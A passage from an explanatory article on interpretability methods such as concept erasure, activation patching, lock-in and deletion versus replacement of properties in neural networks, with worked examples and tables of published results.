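The first objection is right about the tiny network, though the 20 per cent depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If the remaining parts of h₃ and the misleading direction are each rescaled to length 1, both have their full effect. The output of this network is a single number that depends on the activations along only one direction, so the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones there. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden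 units swaps the roles of the two directions.

The second objection is weaker. The model initially favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7 per cent of that preference (measured in log-odds) leaves roughly 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction in one component, even if it rarely changes the answer. The third objection doesn't apply to the experiment in the table because it used new names and sentence templates for testing.

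The −8 per cent is the most important figure for working out what GPT-2 normally uses. The MLP's whole activation changes with the order of the names, but that change does nothing to help the model give the other answer. The learned direction's effect isn't evidence that the model relies on this MLP, though Wu and colleagues may be right that the direction reveals something about the network's latent structure.

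Residualisation, mean projection and LEACE are less prone to this problem. For a property with two values, all three move activations along the line between the class means. In the tiny network, h₂ is zero for every input, so that line has no h₂ component. INLP moves activations along its probes' directions, which can include coordinates where the class means are equal.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping everything. If swapping the whole activation moves the answer by 1 and swapping one part moves it by 3, swapping the rest must move it back by 2. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the part isolates the property more cleanly.

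Training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to find one whose effect exceeds that of the whole activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, swapping one DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole activation. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by changing only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the whole activation's effect instead of maximising its own. Residualisation and LEACE are fitted to labels, not to the network's output, so they don't select for inflated effects. They could still produce one by accident, and swapping the whole activation for that of a matched input is a good way to check.

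### Why performance can hold

If performance doesn't drop, the simplest explanation is that the property is still in the activations, as it was after Jiang's single-direction ablations. Even when linear probes can no longer detect the property, later layers may use information about it that is encoded nonlinearly.

A small drop can also mislead if one class is much more common than the other. Suppose 90 per cent of subjects are singular, and the later layers choose the verb form according to which class mean is nearer. An eraser that preserves the overall mean moves both class means to a point nine tenths of the way from the plural mean to the singular one. If the activations vary little around that point, the network now treats every subject as singular. Accuracy falls only from 100 to 90 per cent, although the network can no longer distinguish singular from plural. Scoring the classes separately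 reveals this, because accuracy is still 100 per cent for singular subjects but zero for plural ones.

Other parts of the network can also make up for the loss. Attention can bring the property back from neighbouring words, as probably happened when BERT's later layers recovered part of speech after an early erasure. Some components are inactive until an earlier one fails, and then take over its job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a simple model:

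y = x + f

Here x normally equals the input u, and f is the contribution of a later component. Suppose f is 0 when x equals u, but becomes u if an experimenter changes x. Setting x to 0 then leaves the output at u, so the ablation has no effect even though x supplied the entire output before.

The same null result can arise in a network that never uses x. If f is always −x, the output is 0 whatever the value of x, so ablating x changes nothing. Recording f during an unedited run distinguishes the two cases, since f is 0 in the first case and −u in the second. *The Hydra Effect* reports that both models describe behaviour in real language models surprisingly well.

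Normalisation can also compensate for an ablation, without any backup component. Suppose an activation holds two copies of a signal, (3, 3), and the next step rescales it to length 1 and adds the coordinates. The total is 1.41. Deleting one copy leaves (0, 3), which rescales to (0, 1) and gives a total of 1. The total falls by 29 per cent, whereas without rescaling it would fall by half.

An edit at every position in a layer blocks some of these routes. Tanyel and Ayvaz call all the positions of one layer a complete cut, because in an ordinary transformer the input can affect the output only through them. If an eraser removed all information about the property from the whole cut, later layers could not rebuild it. Linear erasure at each position doesn't achieve this, because it can leave nonlinear traces, and two positions together may encode a property that neither encodes alone.

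### Cues that have already had their effect

The network may also have used the property before the edit. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this in image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as the land or water behind a bird. For each image, they made a matched version without the cue and ran both through the same classifier. They then took one layer at a time and replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matched image. They measured the share of the cue's effect that this removed:

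W = (original score − score after the edit) / (original score − score without the cue)

The score is the classifier's output for the class it originally predicted. If W is 1, the edit works as well as removing the cue from the image, and if W is 0, it has no effect. Wang and Lu also measured the share of the difference between the two runs that remained at the cue's location.

Replacing the activations at that location removed most of the cue's effect in early layers but very little in later layers. Wang and Lu call this loss of control "lock-in" when W stays low over several layers in a row.

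| Dataset and network | Images with stable lock-in | Median depth of onset |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% |

In 80 to 89 per cent of cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread away from the cue's location before the edit stopped working. The cue still influenced the prediction through other positions. A researcher who edited only the original location in a late layer would see almost no change and might conclude that the classifier ignored the background.

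Some lock-in is inevitable in ViT-B/16, because the standard version of this vision transformer classifies from a separate summary position. Replacing activations at the image positions after the last layer therefore cannot affect its answer. But control usually disappears not much more than halfway through the network, which is earlier than this design requires. Wang and Lu found that the best edit before lock-in raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 6.1 to 8.6 points more than the best edit after it. Their edit replaces activations and isn't a linear erasure, but an eraser applied only at the cue's location would also be less effective after lock-in. Lasri and colleagues found a similar pattern for nouns in BERT.

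### Deleting a property or setting it to another value

A researcher can also change a property's value instead of deleting it. For example, after subtracting the mean activation for singular nouns from a singular noun's activation, the researcher can add the mean for plural nouns. If the later layers use grammatical number, the verb the model predicts should become plural.

This prediction is more specific than predicting a drop in accuracy. When a network chooses between two verb forms, general damage tends to push accuracy towards 50 per cent. It is unlikely to make the network choose the wrong form nearly every time, as BERT did when Hao and Linzen shifted its activations towards the opposite grammatical number. However, the effect of replacement could still come from a correlated property. If plural nouns are less often animate in the data, adding the difference between the plural and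 singular means also makes the activation look less animate.

Canby and colleagues compared deletion and replacement directly, using BERT and sentences from Wikipedia in which a verb had to agree with its subject. They edited the activation at the masked verb, then examined it with separate probes trained on unedited activations. They scored each method on three measures from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness:** how close the probe's output for subject number comes to the intended result. After replacement, the probe should be certain of the new value. After deletion, it should give singular and plural 50 per cent each.
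- **Selectivity:** how little the edit changes the probe's output for another property, here the number of a different noun just before the verb.
- **Reliability:** the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either of them is low.

The table shows the scores for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack make small changes to the activation until a nonlinear probe predicts the other value.

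| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

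The nonlinear replacements were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE, which delete the property, were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues attribute this to the deletion. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence, but English has no version of the noun without number, so no real sentence gives the activation that deletion is meant to produce.

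That is a good argument, but the scoring also favours replacement. Suppose that after a deletion the probe is 99 per cent sure of "singular" for a random half of the sentences and 99 per cent sure of "plural" for the others. Its output contains no information about number, and a refitted probe would be at chance. Yet completeness is only 0.02, because a full score requires the probe to give "singular" and "plural" 50 per cent each for every sentence. A high score is easier to reach with replacement, since moving an activation too far towards the plural still counts as complete. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE or residualisation, so their results don't show how well those methods work.

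They also found that more reliable methods changed BERT's behaviour more, which is partly a matter of arithmetic. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, perfect deletion should reduce that to about 50 per cent, and perfect replacement to almost zero.

Deletion is also difficult when a property has no natural "absent" value. A chest X-ray can show no tube, but every job applicant has some level of education. Suppose a CV screener gives otherwise identical applicants a score of 0.2 if they left school at 16, 0.6 if they have a degree and 0.7 if they have a doctorate. If an eraser sets education to the average of the three, everyone scores 0.5. The score of the applicant with a degree falls by 0.1, which matches neither the rise of 0.1 from changing the degree to a doctorate nor the fall of 0.4 from changing it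 to leaving school at 16.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which every effect measured is that of changing a characteristic from one specified value to another. Its three datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. For each, they wrote a causal model that determines a person's characteristics from one another and from random noise. A language model then turns the characteristics into a text. To create a comparison text, they change one characteristic, keep the noise fixed, update any others that depend on it, and have the language model write the text again. The effect on a classifier is the difference between its predictions for the two texts.

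Toker and colleagues used these effects to test several explanation methods, including linear erasure, on five models. Matching methods, which look for similar texts with a different value, performed best overall when they measured similarity with a model fine-tuned on the same dataset. The explanations still left substantial room for improvement.

An erasure result may differ from the benchmark's effect even if the erasure is perfect. If education influences work experience in the causal model, changing education also changes experience. An eraser instead removes whatever the activations share with education, including traces of the characteristics that influenced education. The benchmark's texts are also synthetic, so methods could rank differently on real CVs.

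### Necessity, sufficiency and dependence

The claim that a network "uses" a property can mean several things:

- **Necessity at one layer:** the network performs worse if the property is missing from that layer, while everything else runs as usual.
- **Sufficiency:** setting the property to another value at that layer is enough to change the output accordingly.
- **Dependence of the whole network:** the output would change if the property of the input changed.

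A component can be sufficient for an output without being necessary for it, and a network can depend on a signal even when no single copy of that signal is necessary. Suppose a network has two copies of a yes-or-no signal and answers "yes" if either copy is on. Turning on one copy is sufficient for a "yes", but neither copy is necessary when both are on. The network still depends on the signal, because it answers "no" when both are off. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction was enough to shift GPT-2's preference, although the MLP as a whole contributed almost nothing to that preference. In Wang and Lu's experiments, the classifier depended on the background, but the activations at the background's location were no longer needed in late layers.

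Changing the input is the most direct test of whether the whole network depends on a property, and it needs no access to activations. Toker and colleagues found that some models, such as GPT-4o, hardly changed their predictions when demographic characteristics in the text changed, possibly because of safety training. That is evidence of how these models behave on those texts, but it doesn't show whether some layer encodes the characteristics or where their influence stops. Erasure can help answer those questions.

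The next table gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports. A "matched edit" is a control that changes the activations about as much as the eraser does. When there is no drop, it is useful to apply the same eraser somewhere it should cause one, to show that the experiment could have detected a drop.

| New probes after removal | Control | Behaviour | Strongest claim about the network |
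|---|---|---|---|
| Still read the property | Matched edits do little damage | Drop | Later layers use something in what the eraser removed, which may not be the property. |
| Still read the property | Any | No drop | Later layers don't need what the eraser removed. The property itself remains untested. |
| At chance | Matched edits do as much damage | Drop | None about the property. |
| At chance | Matched edits do little damage | Drop | Later layers need the property or something correlated with it at this layer. |
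| At chance | Matched edits do little damage, and the data rule out the likely correlated properties | Drop | Later layers need the property's information at this layer. |
| Report the new value after replacement | Matched edits don't shift the output the same way, and the data rule out the likely correlated properties | Output follows the new value | Setting the property at this layer is sufficient to change the answer. |
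| Linear probes at chance, nonlinear probes above it | The same eraser causes a drop elsewhere | No drop | Later layers don't need the property's linear trace at this place. |
| All at chance | The same eraser causes a drop elsewhere | No drop | Later layers probably don't need the property at this place, though they may get it from elsewhere. |
| All at chance at every position and layer | The same method causes a drop for a property known to matter | No drop | The network probably doesn't depend on the property for this task. |

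Each claim applies only to the task and kind of input tested. A drop in performance after erasing part of speech from BERT's final layer, even with good controls, wouldn't show that BERT has grammatical categories separate from its information about which word belongs in the gap.
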